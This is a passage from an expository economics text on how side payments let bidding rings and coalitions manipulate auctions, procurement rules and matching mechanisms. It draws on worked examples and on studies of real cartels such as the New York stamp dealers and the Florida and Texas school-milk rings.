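*q*(*v*) · (1 − *F*(*v*))/*f*(*v*).

If the ratio falls as *v* rises, the ring would like to give the best chances to members with low values. Members would then have a reason to misreport their values, so the best the ring can do is give everyone the same chance. In the example the ratio is 1 − *v*, and the average of *q*(*v*)(1 − *v*) for each bidder is 1/6 under competition, where *q*(*v*) = *v*, and 1/4 with equal chances, where *q*(*v*) = 1/2.

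The condition fails when very high values are common enough. Suppose the reserve price is 1 and the chance that a bidder's value exceeds *v* is 1/*v*², so the ratio is *v*/2. If both bidders bid 1, their total surplus averages 1. If they compete, it averages 4/3, because the painting always goes to the bidder who values it more, and occasionally the difference in their values is large. A weak cartel would therefore not help them, but a strong one would raise their average total surplus to 5/3.

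### The knockout auction

Rings call their internal auction a knockout. McAfee and McMillan's version, which suits a ring that includes every bidder in an ordinary sealed-bid auction, works as follows.

1. Before the seller's auction, each member submits a sealed bid for the right to be the ring's only serious bidder.
2. The highest bidder wins this right and pays their bid to the other members in equal shares.
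3. The winner bids the reserve price in the seller's auction, and the others stay out or bid less.

*Bidding rings and the winner's curse* (Hendricks, Porter and Tan, 2008) gives a formula for the knockout bids of two members. If values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 and there is no reserve price, each bids a third of their value. Members with values of 60 and 30 therefore bid 20 and 10. The first pays the second 20, pays the seller nothing for the painting, and gains 40. If they had competed, the first would have gained 30 and the second nothing.

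Neither member can do better with another bid. If the member who values the painting at 60 bid 21, they would also beat a rival whose value was between 60 and 63, which happens 3 per cent of the time. They would then get a painting worth 60 for about 20 instead of receiving about 20, a gain of about 20 in those cases, or 0.60 on average. But they would also pay 1 more in the 60 per cent of cases where they would have won anyway, which costs 0.60 on average and cancels the gain.

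Graham and Marshall (1987), in *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions*, design a knockout for rings that may face outside bidders. Their procedure for a second-price auction has four steps. They based their model partly on interviews with auctioneers and ring members, including a retired auctioneer who said he had never attended an auction without a ring in 40 years.

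1. A banker from outside the auction, the "ring center", pays every member the same fixed sum.
2. Each member reports a value to the center.
3. The center tells the member with the highest report to bid that amount in the seller's auction, and tells the others not to bid or to bid zero.
4. If this member wins, they pay the seller the second-highest bid in that auction. If the second-highest report within the ring is greater than this price, they also pay the center the difference.

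Suppose two ring members value a painting at 100 and 80, and an outsider values it at 50. The first member wins, pays the seller 50 and pays the center 30. The total is 80, the same as in an honest second-price auction, so honesty is a dominant strategy in the knockout for the same reason. The fixed sum that the center pays each member does not affect incentives because it does not depend on the reports. The center sets it to break even on average. With two members and no outsiders, in the example with values up to 100, the center collects 33 on average and pays each member about 17.

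Graham and Marshall assume that all bidders' values come from the same distribution. Hendricks and colleagues credit George Mailath and Peter Zemsky (1991) with showing that any group of bidders can collude efficiently in a second-price auction even when their values come from different distributions.

### Paying people who would never have won

Under either knockout, each member of the two-person ring can expect about 17 more than they would get from competing, whatever their value. Even someone who thinks the painting is worthless can expect to gain this much, so people with no interest in paintings have a reason to join. Online, people also have a reason to join several times. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* finds that people can use false identities to exploit any ring that always picks the member with the highest value and shares out all the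 gains.

Graham and Marshall report that real rings deal with free riders by forming rings within the ring. *A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel* (Asker 2010) recounts the 1919 sale of the Ruxley Lodge library in England, when such rings were legal. A ring of 81 booksellers bought books for £3,161 and then held several knockout auctions among themselves. The participants in each round shared its proceeds equally, and only the more successful bidders went on to the next. The ring shrank from 81 to 24, then 15, then 8, and the extra rounds raised another £10,292. A bookseller who had little interest in the books collected a share of the first round and little else.

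A seller who expects a ring may also raise the reserve price. With two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the seller's best reserve price is 50 if the bidders compete and about 58 if they collude. At those prices, competing bidders together gain 16.7 on average, but the ring gains only 15.3. The seller's average revenue also falls, from 41.7 to 38.5. Graham and Marshall find that, with values distributed this way, members of a ring that includes every bidder are worse off than competing bidders whenever there are fewer than five bidders. But at any given reserve price, each bidder still does better by joining, so they may all end up in a ring that they would prefer not to exist.

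### Why losers don't simply outbid the winner

The runner-up in a second-price auction has no reason to break the agreement, but in other auctions a ring member can gain by breaking it. Thomas (2001), in *Collusion and Optimal Reserve Prices in Repeated Procurement Auctions*, describes two suppliers with costs of 3 and 4 whose ring tells them to bid 6 and 7. The second supplier can bid slightly less than 6 and win the contract.

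Suppliers who meet often can deter each other from breaking a collusive agreement by threatening to compete in future. Thomas finds that a strong cartel can sustain collusion more easily than a weak one, and the example of the two bidders for the painting illustrates why. Suppose they meet at a new auction every month, values still run from 0 to 100, everyone sees the winning price, and a bidder who breaks the agreement faces competition in every later auction.

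In the weak cartel, the temptation to cheat is greatest for a bidder with a value of 100, who can outbid the other and win for certain instead of half the time. Cheating gains this bidder 50 but costs about 8 in each later auction, because the average payoff falls from 25 under collusion to about 17 under competition. In the strong cartel, the temptation is greatest when both values are close to 100. The loser of the knockout can then take the painting and forgo a side payment of 33, for a gain of about 67. But collusion now yields an average payoff of 33, so cheating costs about 17 in each later auction. The weak cartel's agreement therefore holds if the bidders value next month's money at 6/7 or more of today's, while the strong cartel's holds at 4/5 or more.

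According to *Recurrent losers* (2026), a study of sham bids in public procurement, new competitors and the difficulty of renegotiating agreements have historically threatened cartels more than secret cheating has.

### One procurement problem, solved twice

The effect of side payments on the designer is clearest in Hagen's procurement problem, because Hagen solves it both for suppliers who can exchange money and goods and for suppliers who can't. A buyer wants identical units from several suppliers. Each supplier's costs are private, and each additional unit costs a supplier more than the last. The buyer wants a rule under which no supplier or group of suppliers can gain by misreporting costs.

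If the suppliers can exchange both money and units, the rule has to be reallocation-proof. Hagen proves that the buyer then has to set one price per unit, the same for all suppliers and independent of their reports, and let each supplier sell as many units as they like. (The buyer can also add fixed payments or charges.)

The proof starts with bribes alone, as in Schummer's theorem. To withstand them, a mechanism must make each supplier's payoff independent of the others' reports, so each supplier faces a fixed list of prices. If suppliers can also exchange units, these lists must be the same. Suppose the buyer pays Ann 6 per unit and Bob 4, and Bob's next unit would cost him 5, so he won't sell it to the buyer. Ann can claim lower costs, sell the buyer one more unit at 6, and pay Bob 5.50 to make it. Each of them gains 0.50.

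Even a rule that ignores all reports can fail to withstand side payments. If the buyer orders ten units from each supplier for a fixed sum, a supplier with high costs will pay one with low costs to make some of its units. Hagen admits that this deal does no obvious harm, since it lowers the suppliers' costs without changing the buyer's bill.

If the suppliers can't exchange anything, the rule only has to pass the strong test, so the price may depend on how many suppliers are willing to sell. Suppose the buyer offers two suppliers 6 per unit if both are willing and 4 if only one is. The first unit costs one supplier 2 and the other 6.50, and neither can make a second unit for less than 6.

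| | Cheaper supplier's gain | Dearer supplier's gain | Buyer's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0 | 1 unit for 4 |
| Dearer supplier pretends to be willing | 6 − 2 = 4 | 6 − 6.50 = −0.50 | 2 units for 12 |

The more expensive supplier loses 0.50 by misreporting, so the rule passes the strong test. But the cheaper supplier gains 2, so both are better off if it pays the other between 0.50 and 2. The buyer then pays three times as much for twice as many units.

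The rule works for any number of suppliers, *n*. The buyer fixes *n* prices in advance, one for each group size, and starts by offering the highest. Anyone who refuses drops out, and the buyer offers the rest the price for a group of their size, which can't be higher. This continues until everyone left accepts. A group can gain only by raising the final price, which requires a member to stay in and sell at a loss, much as one member of a coalition has to buy at a loss under Moulin and Shenker's equal cost shares. Hagen proves that every rule that passes the strong test, treats suppliers alike and pays them all the same price per unit gives them the same payoffs as a rule of this kind.

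### What the buyer gives up

Even without side payments, the buyer can end up with nothing. If the two first-unit costs are 5 and 7, the supplier with cost 7 refuses the price of 6. The supplier with cost 5 then refuses the price of 4, so the buyer gets nothing, although that supplier would have sold at 6. Hagen proves that when costs are high enough, the buyer gets nothing under any rule that passes the strong test and never makes a supplier sell at a loss.

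These rules also can't reliably buy from the cheapest supplier. Suppose the buyer needs one unit and wants it from whichever of Ann and Bob has the lower cost. Under the strong test, a joint lie that leaves everybody's quantities unchanged must also leave their payments unchanged. Ann's payment can therefore depend only on who supplies the unit. Say she receives *s* if she supplies it and *t* if Bob does.

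Suppose Ann is paid *s* if she supplies the unit and *t* if she doesn't, and her cost is 3. If Bob's cost is 4, Ann should supply the unit, and she must not gain by exaggerating her cost, so *s* − 3 must be at least *t*. If Bob's cost is 2, he should supply it, and Ann must not gain by understating her cost, so *t* must be at least *s* − 3. Together, these conditions require *s* − *t* to be exactly 3. But if Ann's cost is 3.10, the same argument requires *s* − *t* to be exactly 3.10, so the same two payments can't work for both costs.

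The extra prices may not be worth much to the buyer. Hagen shows that if the suppliers' costs are independent and come from the same distribution, and every unit is worth the same to the buyer, a single fixed price does at least as well on average as any rule with several prices. When the other suppliers drop out, the buyer learns nothing about the one who remains, and each supplier is equally likely to be the one left. The buyer therefore has no reason to offer that supplier a different price. In this case, a buyer using rules of this kind loses nothing by also guarding against side payments. The extra prices can help when the buyer knows some suppliers are likely to be cheaper than others.

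A seller of a single object may want a rule that withstands manipulation by pairs who can't pay each other and leaves anyone who has no use for the object unaffected. *Characterizing pairwise strategy-proof rules in object allocation problems with money* (Shinozaki 2022) shows that the only such rules offer the object to people in a fixed order, each at a preset price. For example, the seller may offer a painting to Ann for 50 and, if she refuses, to Bob for 40. If Ann values it at 60 and Bob at 100, she loses 10 by refusing and he gains 60. Both would gain if he paid her enough to refuse, so the rule withstands them only if he can't. To withstand pairs who can pay each other, a rule must keep each person's payoff independent of the other's report. With one painting, this means that only one person, whom the seller names in advance, can ever gain from buying it.

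### Inside a ring of stamp dealers

The best evidence of how real rings use side payments comes from Asker, who obtained the records of a ring of 11 wholesale stamp dealers from the New York attorney general's antitrust bureau. The ring rigged auctions, mostly in New York, for at least 15 years, until an outside dealer alerted the authorities in 1997. The records cover more than 1,700 knockouts in a single year.

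Before each auction, members of the ring sent sealed bids to a taxi driver employed as the ring's agent. The driver identified the highest bidder for each lot and usually bid at the auction on that member's behalf, up to the member's sealed bid. Members settled the side payments every quarter. In June 1997, the ring bought a lot at Sotheby's for $6,750.

| Member | Knockout bid | Side payment |
|---|---|---|
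| A | $9,000 | pays $625 |
| G | $8,000 | receives $437.50 |
| B | $7,500 | receives $187.50 |
| J | $5,100 | none |

The ring calculated the payments in steps. The first step was the $750 between the auction price and B's bid. A kept half, and B and G shared the other half. The second step was the $500 between B's bid and G's. A kept half, and G received the rest. J had bid less than the auction price and got nothing.

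This system gave members a reason to exaggerate their bids. If G had bid $8,400, his payment would have been $637.50, although he risked winning stamps he didn't want at that price. Knockout bids were therefore higher than true values. The taxi driver used the highest of them as the ring's limit in the real auction, so the ring sometimes paid more than any of its members thought the stamps were worth.

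Bidders outside the ring lost stamps they would have won in an honest auction, or paid more for them. Asker estimates that the harm to them was of the same order of magnitude as the harm to sellers, who occasionally benefited from the inflated bids. If the knockout bids are treated as true values, the sellers' estimated losses on lots the ring won are about twice Asker's estimate.

Graham and Marshall's fixed payment would not have caused this overbidding, but it pays every member the same amount, including those who would never have won anything. Asker suggests that the dealers chose their system because some members were weaker than others. At least one dealer joined mainly for the side payments, and the ring expelled another in its early years because the other members felt he was interested only in collecting the payments.

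### School milk in Florida and Texas

*A Study of Collusion in First-Price Auctions* (Pesendorfer, 2000) compares two rings of dairies that supplied milk to schools in the 1980s. School boards awarded each contract to the lowest sealed bid. Ten firms in Florida and seven in Texas pleaded guilty to rigging bids.

The Florida ring paid its members. One dairy's indictment describes an agreement to "provide compensation to another co-conspirator for submitting collusive, noncompetitive and rigged bids". Pesendorfer found no legal evidence of side payments in Texas.

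A ring that can't pay its members has to give each of them enough contracts to keep them satisfied, so their market shares should be stable. With side payments, the ring can give each contract to the firm with the lowest cost, so shares can vary more. The data from Florida and Texas fit this difference. One Florida firm won 33 per cent of the contracts in 1982, 1 per cent in 1983 and 19 per cent in 1984, while the leading Texas firm's share never changed by more than about 3 percentage points from one year to the next. On a log-odds scale, firms' shares of contracts varied around their own averages almost three times as much in Florida as in Texas.

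Firms in Texas also kept their customers more often, with the previous year's supplier winning 79 per cent of contracts there and 41 per cent in Florida. When a Texas cartel firm lost one school district, it typically gained another in the same year, which suggests that members traded contracts instead of money.

Pesendorfer considers other explanations for the difference. Florida merged many small contracts into larger ones, which could make shares jump, but the difference remains when he compares the same school districts over time. Texas also had potential competitors, with an average of 5.8 bidders per county over the period. The evidence for side payments in Florida is strong because the indictment and the data agree, but the evidence against them in Texas is weaker because payments may have left no trace.

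If the Texas ring didn't pay its members, it may have lost very little. McAfee and McMillan's result that a weak cartel can't do better than identical bids applies to a single sale. But with several contracts, members can show which ones they value most. In Pesendorfer's scheme, each firm ranks the contracts, and the firm that ranks a contract highest wins it. The ring settles ties with a coin toss.

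Suppose two firms divide two contracts, and each firm's gain from each contract is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Half the time their rankings differ, so each firm gets its favourite and their total gain averages 4/3. When their rankings are the same, they toss coins and their total gain averages 1. The overall average is 7/12 per contract, halfway between the weak cartel's 1/2 and the strong cartel's 2/3 for a single sale.

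Pesendorfer proves that a ring's gain per contract without side payments approaches that of a strong cartel as the number of contracts grows, provided a firm's costs for different contracts are independent. The Texas data contain 136 contracts a year on average. Side payments also raise the risk of prosecution, so a ring with that many contracts may be better off without them. A ring that faces one large contract can't share the gains by dividing contracts among its members.

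### Strangers in a laboratory

Field data can't show what the same bidders would have done without side payments. *Collusion through Communication in Auctions* (Agranov and Yariv, 2017) tested the effect of side payments with 388 people at the University of California, Irvine. Pairs of strangers bid for an object that was worth a random number of points between 0 and 100 to each of them, with 100 points equal to a dollar. Most played ten rounds, with a new random pairing each time.

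Some pairs of bidders couldn't communicate, some could exchange messages before bidding, and some could also send each other money after seeing the result. Nobody could make a binding promise. A bidder who cares only about their own earnings never sends money after the auction, so in theory the option makes no difference.

| | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 50.2 | 48.3 |
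| Messages only | 36.5 | 28.3 |
| Messages and side payments | 8.7 | 8.0 |

Side payments made very low prices much more common. When bidders could only exchange messages, fewer than 14 per cent of first-price auctions and fewer than 23 per cent of second-price auctions ended with a price of 2 points or less. When they could also make side payments, the figures were 71 and 79 per cent. The most common plan was for both bidders to reveal their values and let the one with the higher value win at a price near zero. In these cases the winners gave away 44 per cent of their surplus on average, and the most common gift was exactly half.

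Side payments also made bidders more honest with each other. Without side payments, bidders seldom revealed their values and often understated them when they did. When side payments were allowed, most told the truth, and the bidder with the higher value won the object about as often as without communication.

This experiment weakens the objection that colluders can't rely on each other's promises. The subjects trusted strangers to pay them after the auction, and most winners paid. But each auction had only two bidders and stakes of at most a dollar, so the losers gave up little by standing aside. A supplier who stays out of the bidding for a contract worth millions has more reason to want a guarantee of payment.

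Agranov and Yariv also had pairs meet repeatedly, with messages but without side payments. These pairs tended to take turns winning, whatever the object was worth to each of them, so it more often went to the bidder who valued it less. In first-price auctions, the seller also received considerably more than when strangers could pay each other.

### How common are side payments?

Agranov and Yariv counted 438 bid-rigging cases among the US Department of Justice's antitrust cases since 1994, and 148 of them explicitly mention transfers between the colluders. Colluders don't always pay each other in cash. In a case decided in 1984, a highway-paving company won contracts in Oklahoma after its competitors agreed not to bid against it, then gave one of them a subcontract.

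Side payments make rings harder to recognise from auction results. As *Recurrent losers* points out, a ring that can pay its supporting bidders doesn't need to let them win, so an investigator who looks for firms that take turns winning may miss it. A firm that keeps losing may be paid by the winner or may have higher costs, and *Recurrent losers* describes telling the two apart as a major challenge.

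Bidders don't always form a ring even when the law allows it. From 1954 to 1970, US oil companies could legally bid together for federal drilling leases off the coasts of Louisiana and Texas, but they seldom did, especially for the less promising areas. Hendricks and colleagues offer an explanation based on the companies' uncertainty about how much oil there was. Each company had its own survey, and a lease's value depended on what all the surveys showed together.

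A company with a poor survey is cautious when it competes, because it is likely to win only if everyone else's survey is poor too. A ring that pools its information removes this danger, so the company can demand more money for its cooperation. A company with a good survey then pays the government less but its partners more, and it may do better by bidding alone. Hendricks and colleagues find that the ring can still form if refusing to join would reveal that a company has a good survey, because its rivals would then bid more aggressively.

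## What do side payments change in matching markets?

Some markets don't use prices to decide who gets what. Public schools don't sell places to the families who would pay the most, and a central body may assign trainee doctors to hospitals using each side's ranking of the other. Members of a group can misreport these rankings too, and side payments can make a lie worthwhile.

*College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley, 1962) described deferred acceptance, a method for such markets that Boston adopted for its public schools in 2005. If every employer has one post, the method works as follows.

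1. Each applicant applies to their favourite employer.
2. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others.
3. Rejected applicants apply to the next employer on their lists. Employers again keep only the best applicant so far, and this continues until there are no more rejections.

The result is stable, meaning no applicant and employer would both rather have each other than their current matches. An applicant who prefers another employer has already applied there, and that employer turned them down for someone it liked better. Gale and Shapley also prove that each applicant does at least as well in this matching as in any other stable matching.

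Suppose applicant A ranks three employers in the order Y, X, Z, while applicants B and C both rank them X, Y, Z. Employer X ranks the applicants A, C, B, employer Y ranks them B, A, C, and Z will take anyone. A applies to Y, and B and C apply to X, which rejects B. B then applies to Y, which drops A. A applies to X, which drops C. C applies to Y, is rejected, and ends up at Z. A gets X and B gets Y, so each gets their second choice.

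### A favour that costs nothing

Dubins and Freedman (1981), in *Machiavelli and the Gale-Shapley Algorithm*, prove that no group of applicants can lie in a way that gets every member a better employer. In particular, no applicant can gain by lying alone. Deferred acceptance therefore passes the weak test for groups of applicants.

Dubins and Freedman at first expected a stronger result, that if one liar does better, another must do worse. David Gale showed them a counterexample almost the same as the market above. If C applies to Z first, A gets Y and B gets X without any rejections.

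| Choice that each participant gets | A | B | C | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 2nd | 2nd | 3rd | 1st | 1st |
| C lists Z first | 1st | 1st | 3rd | 3rd | 2nd |

C gets Z either way, so C loses nothing by lying, and any payment from A or B is enough to make lying worthwhile. The runner-up in a second-price auction is in the same position. The employers end up worse off. Cho (2016), in *Two-Sided Matching Theory*, uses the same market to show that applicants may still have swaps they would all accept, even in their best stable matching.

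C has no reason to cheat A and B when submitting the list, since an honest list would also lead to Z. But if the matching isn't binding, C can cheat them afterwards. X now has B, its last choice, and X and C prefer each other to their current matches. So C can take the money and then the job at X, and B loses the post that the payment was supposed to secure.

C also has to know what the others want. If A ranked Z above X, A would get Z and C would get X under honest lists, so C would lose a first choice by listing Z first. A and B have a smaller problem because either can wait for the other to pay.

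### Why the group needs an accomplice

The proof of Dubins and Freedman's theorem shows how people like C arise. Suppose that all the liars are winners, meaning applicants who do better after the lie. Each winner ends up at an employer that rejected them when everybody was honest.

Suppose first that a winner takes an employer that would otherwise have hired Dan, who is not a winner. Dan must end up somewhere he likes less. The employer prefers Dan to the winner, because it would otherwise have rejected the winner and kept Dan. So Dan and the employer, who both reported honestly, would rather have each other. This is impossible, because deferred acceptance always produces a matching that is stable for the lists it receives.

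Otherwise, the winners only swap employers among themselves. In the honest procedure, one of these employers receives the last application that a winner makes to any of them. That employer has already rejected the winner it gets after the lie, so it is holding somebody it likes better, and it now drops that person. The dropped person can't be a winner, because a winner would later have to apply to another of these employers, and this was the last such application. So the dropped person is an outsider, say Dan again, who still prefers this employer to whatever he gets after the lie. The employer also prefers Dan to the winner it gets after the lie, so this case is impossible too.

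In the example, the last application by a winner is A's application to X, and X drops C. A and B can swap only if C hides their wish to work at X.

Huang generalizes this in *Cheating by Men in the Gale-Shapley Stable Matching Algorithm*. A "cabal" is a ring of applicants who each prefer the employer of the person before them to their own. Accomplices are applicants who would block the swap because they want one of these employers and it prefers them to the member due to get it. Each accomplice ranks any such employer below the one they would get by being honest. The cabal members then swap employers, and every other applicant gets the same employer as before. C, for example, only needs to move X below Z and can leave Y at the top, since Y would choose A over C anyway. Any lie that helps some applicants and hurts no others must work this way.

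A group without money might try to reward its accomplices by drawing lots among several possible swaps, so that an accomplice in one swap has a chance of winning in another. Huang proves that this can't give every liar a chance to gain without any risk of loss. The reason is the same as before. Among all the people who win in any of the swaps, one made the last application to any of these people's employers. The person who lost a place because of that application wins in none of the swaps but has to lie in at least one.

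Huang then considers applicants who take turns accepting a worse match to help each other. In the printed example, three men are supposed to move from their third choices to an average rank of 8/3. But if one of them submits the false list in the example, it sets off further rejections that Huang overlooks, and all three end up with their fourth choices. Paying an accomplice is much simpler than finding a favour that they can return.

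### Payments from the other side

Employers can also pay applicants to lie. Suppose applicant D ranks three employers U, V, W; applicant E ranks them V, U, W; and applicant F ranks W first. Employer U ranks the applicants E, F, D; employer V ranks them D, E, F; and W accepts anyone. If everyone is honest, all three applicants get their first choices.

Suppose F applies to U first. U prefers F to D and drops D, who applies to V. V drops E, who applies to U. U then drops F, who goes to W as before. U ends up with E, its first choice, instead of D, its last. V ends up with D, its first choice, instead of E, its second. F loses nothing, so either employer can get F to lie with a token payment, but D and E both lose their first choices.

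Unlike after the swap between A and B, nobody has a reason to undo this result. D still prefers U and E still prefers V, but U prefers E and V prefers D. The new matching is stable under everyone's true preferences, and it would also have resulted if the employers had made the offers.

Without payments, F would have no reason to take part. Mandal (2024), in *Equivalence between individual and group strategy-proofness under stability*, proves that when applicants do the applying in deferred acceptance, only groups made up entirely of employers can manipulate it so that every member gains. Mandal requires every member to gain because this gives each one a clear incentive to join. A payment gives F the same incentive, so a group can then include both applicants and employers. *Two for One & One for All* (2022) studies such mixed coalitions and suggests treating their lies as a bribery problem,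 with a cost for each pair of entries that someone swaps in their list.

U needs F's help only if the rules require it to rank every applicant. In that case U can't get E alone, because only D applies to it. If employers may declare applicants unacceptable, U can refuse D and get E without paying anyone.

When employers may leave applicants off their lists, they hardly need to cooperate with each other either. Shen, Tang and Deng, in *Coalition Manipulation of Gale-Shapley Algorithm*, prove that if each member of any group of employers cuts its list off after the best applicant it could get in a stable matching, all of them get those applicants, and no subgroup can make all its members better off by doing something else. The employers' interests don't conflict, so they have nothing to compensate each other for.

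Coalition members may have conflicting interests if they must rank everybody. *Coalitional Permutation Manipulations in the Gale-Shapley Algorithm* (2015) shows that, with complete lists, members who each choose the best lie for themselves can end up worse off as a group. Finding a joint lie that benefits every member is also NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

Chinese universities began forming leagues in 2010 to examine and rank applicants together, alongside the national entrance exam. Shen and colleagues report that many people believed the leagues could manipulate admissions, and the education ministry urged the leagues to dissolve. Their account of the leagues doesn't mention any payments between the universities.

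### A favour that costs something

In the cases so far, a tiny payment could be enough because the accomplice loses nothing. Under serial dictatorship, where people choose in a fixed order from whatever is left, the payment usually has to cover the accomplice's loss.

Suppose Ann chooses before Bob from two houses, *a* and *b*. Ann values *a* at 10 and *b* at 9, and Bob values *a* at 8 and *b* at 1. Ann takes *a* and Bob gets *b*. If Ann took *b* instead, she would lose 1 and Bob would gain 7, so both would be better off if he paid her any amount between 1 and 7 to switch.

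Serial dictatorship nevertheless passes the strong test, provided that nobody is indifferent between two houses, because every joint lie that changes who gets what hurts a member of the coalition. The first person in the order whose house changes has the same houses to choose from as before, since everybody ahead of them takes the same house. They would make the same choice again if they were honest, so they must be in the coalition. Their original house was their favourite of those available, so they are worse off with a different one.

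But Ann's loss from choosing *b* can be tiny. If she valued *b* at 9.99, Bob could pay her two cents to choose it, and if she valued both houses at 10, the rule would fail even the strong test.

The deal between Ann and Bob does no harm, since it raises the total value of the houses to them from 11 to 17. If they can trade houses, they don't need to lie, because Ann can take *a* and then swap with Bob for the same payment. The payment matters for the rule when the goods can't be traded, as with school places.

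It can also hurt somebody else. Suppose there is a third house, *c*, and Carl chooses between Ann and Bob.

| Value of each house | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, who chooses first | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Carl, who chooses second | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Bob, who chooses third | 8 | 0 | 1 |

If all three are honest, Ann takes *a*, Carl takes *b* and Bob gets *c*. If Bob pays Ann to take *b* instead, Carl gets *c* and Bob gets *a*. Ann loses 1 and Bob gains 7, so any payment between 1 and 7 leaves them both better off. Carl loses 7, and the total value falls from 19 to 18. Ann and Bob couldn't both gain by trading after an honest assignment, since Ann would lose 10 by swapping *a* for *c* and Bob would gain only 7.

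Cho notes that serial dictatorship is strategy-proof and leaves no mutually beneficial swaps among the people choosing, but may be unstable when they are choosing employers who have preferences of their own. A designer who wants stability therefore can't simply switch to serial dictatorship to make accomplices more expensive.

### Houses with prices

Ann and Bob's houses could instead have prices. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik analysed such markets in 1971 as the "assignment game", which *The strategy structure of some coalition formation games* (Demange, 2006) uses as a starting point. Each seller has one house, each buyer wants at most one, and an outcome specifies who buys from whom and at what price. An outcome is stable if no buyer and seller could both do better by trading with each other. Because they can set any price, both could gain exactly when their trade would create more value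 than the two of them currently get in total.

Stable outcomes always exist, and equilibrium prices support them. At these prices, every buyer can have the house they like best, and every house priced above its seller's minimum is sold. There is always a lowest set of equilibrium prices, which is best for all the buyers, and a highest set, which is best for all the sellers. With a single house, the lowest equilibrium price is the second-price auction price.

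Suppose Ann and Bob are the only buyers for houses *a* and *b*, and the sellers would accept any price. Ann values *a* at 1 more than *b*, so *a* has to cost at least 1 more or she would want it too. The lowest equilibrium prices are 1 for *a* and zero for *b*. Ann takes *b* and gains 9, and Bob takes *a* and gains 7. Each buyer gains what the market would lose without them, as under the pivotal rule, so neither can gain by lying alone.

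Bob no longer has to bribe Ann to get the better house, but he can still bribe her to make it cheaper. If Ann claims to value *a* at only 8, its price falls to zero. She still gets *b* for nothing and Bob saves 1, so even a one-cent payment from Bob leaves them both better off.

Demange and Gale (1985), in *The Strategy Structure of Two-Sided Matching Markets*, prove that no group of buyers can lie in a way that makes every member better off when the market uses the lowest equilibrium prices. Their proof doesn't require quasi-linear payoffs, only that a large enough payment could make anyone accept any match. They note that the result assumes no payments between people on the same side of the market.

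The proof splits into the same two cases as the one for deferred acceptance, and the simpler case is when all the buyers lie together. For every buyer to gain, each must get a house that is cheaper than it was. But at the lowest equilibrium prices, at least one of these houses already costs no more than its seller's minimum, so its price can't fall. If they all cost more, their prices could all fall by the same small amount without changing what anybody wants to buy, so the prices wouldn't have been the lowest. When only some buyers lie, an honest buyer outside the group can also keep a price from falling, if that buyer is just as happy with one of the group's houses at its old price. If that house became cheaper, the outsider would want it.

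Demange and Gale's theorem is therefore about each member's own gain. In the example, Ann already gets *b* for nothing, so she can't do better unless she gets *a* for less than 1, which would leave Bob much worse off. Bob's saving of 1 is enough to make the mechanism fail the side-payment test, but it doesn't contradict the theorem.

Sellers lack even this protection against the temptation to lie. Suppose the seller of *b* claims a minimum price of just under 7. Ann would switch to *a* unless its price rose to just under 8, so both prices rise, and the two buyers get payoffs of about 2 and zero. The seller of *a* gains almost 7 without lying. The new prices are nearly the highest equilibrium prices, and Demange and Gale show that sellers can generally bring those about by overstating the minimum they would accept.

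The market could use the highest prices instead, but then the buyers would have a reason to lie. Demange proves that no rule for choosing among stable outcomes makes honesty best for everybody, and that a person can manipulate the choice whenever it isn't one of their favourite stable outcomes. Since a seller can already gain by lying alone, side payments aren't the main weakness on the sellers' side.

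### Pairs who leave together

A group can also manipulate a matching by ignoring it. A firm and a worker who prefer each other to their assigned partners can sign their own contract. A stable matching is meant to leave no such pair, but a matching that is stable without side payments may not be stable when firms and workers can pay each other.

Suppose there are two firms, f1 and f2, and two workers, w1 and w2. Their payoffs before any payments are as follows.

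| Pair | Firm's payoff | Worker's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 and w1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| f2 and w2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| f1 and w2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| f2 and w1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If nobody can pay anyone, the matching of f1 with w1 and f2 with w2 is stable. Firm f1 would rather hire w2, but w2 would lose 3 by moving.

If f1 can pay w2, the matching is unstable. Firm f1 and worker w2 now get 3 each but could get 10 in total as a pair. If f1 hires w2 at a salary of 5, each gets 5. Firm f2 and worker w1 lose their partners and can make nothing together.

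Payments within the original pairs can prevent this. If w1 accepts a pay cut of 2 and f2 gives w2 a rise of 2, the payoffs are 5 for f1, 1 for w1, 1 for f2 and 5 for w2. Firm f1 and worker w2 then have 10 between them, which is all they could make as a pair, so they have no reason to leave. Other salaries also work if f1 and w2 together get at least 10. Since neither can get more than the 6 that their own pair makes, each must get between 4 and 6.

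Salaries can't make every matching stable. If f1 and w2 could make 13 together, they would need to get at least 13 between them to stay in their original pairs, but those two pairs make only 12 in total. With payments, a matching can be stable only if no other matching has a greater total value, whereas a matching that is stable without payments may fall far short of the greatest possible total.

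The effect of side payments also depends on who can make them. Suppose a clearing house fixes the salaries in official matches but can't stop firms from offering private signing bonuses to people who leave. Then no matching in the example is stable. If the clearing house matches w2 with f2, firm f1 can lure w2 away with a bonus. If it matches w2 with f1, at payoffs of 10 for f1 and 0 for w2, then f2 and w2 would both rather match with each other and get 3 each. A ban on payments that covers only the clearing house's own matches can therefore do more damage than allowing payments everywhere.

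A real clearing house also has to persuade people not to sign contracts before it runs. Before American hospitals set up a central match for trainee doctors, medical students received offers as much as two years before the job began. *The (Non)-Existence of Stable Mechanisms in Incomplete Information Environments* (2015) notes that clearing houses which failed to produce stable matchings often struggled to attract participants. But early contracts persisted among Canadian law students and American gastroenterologists even with stable matchings.

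In earlier models that allowed salaries, people signed such contracts because they disliked risk, and those indifferent to risk didn't sign early. The 2015 paper explains the contracts without relying on money or dislike of risk. It assumes that people sign a contract outside the clearing house only if doing so improves their chances of getting a partner at least as good as their first choice, their second choice and so on down the list. Even under this strict condition, every mechanism leaves some group with a reason to sign if people are unsure what others want. If they are also unsure of their own preferences, that group may be as small as a single pair.

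## Does a mechanism hold up better when group members do not know each other's values?

In most of the coalitions so far, members have known each other's values. Carol knew that Ben valued the road at 100, so she could work out which lie to buy from him and the least he would accept for it. If members do not know each other's values, the group has to learn them before it can choose a joint lie, and members may mislead the group for the same reasons they would mislead the designer.

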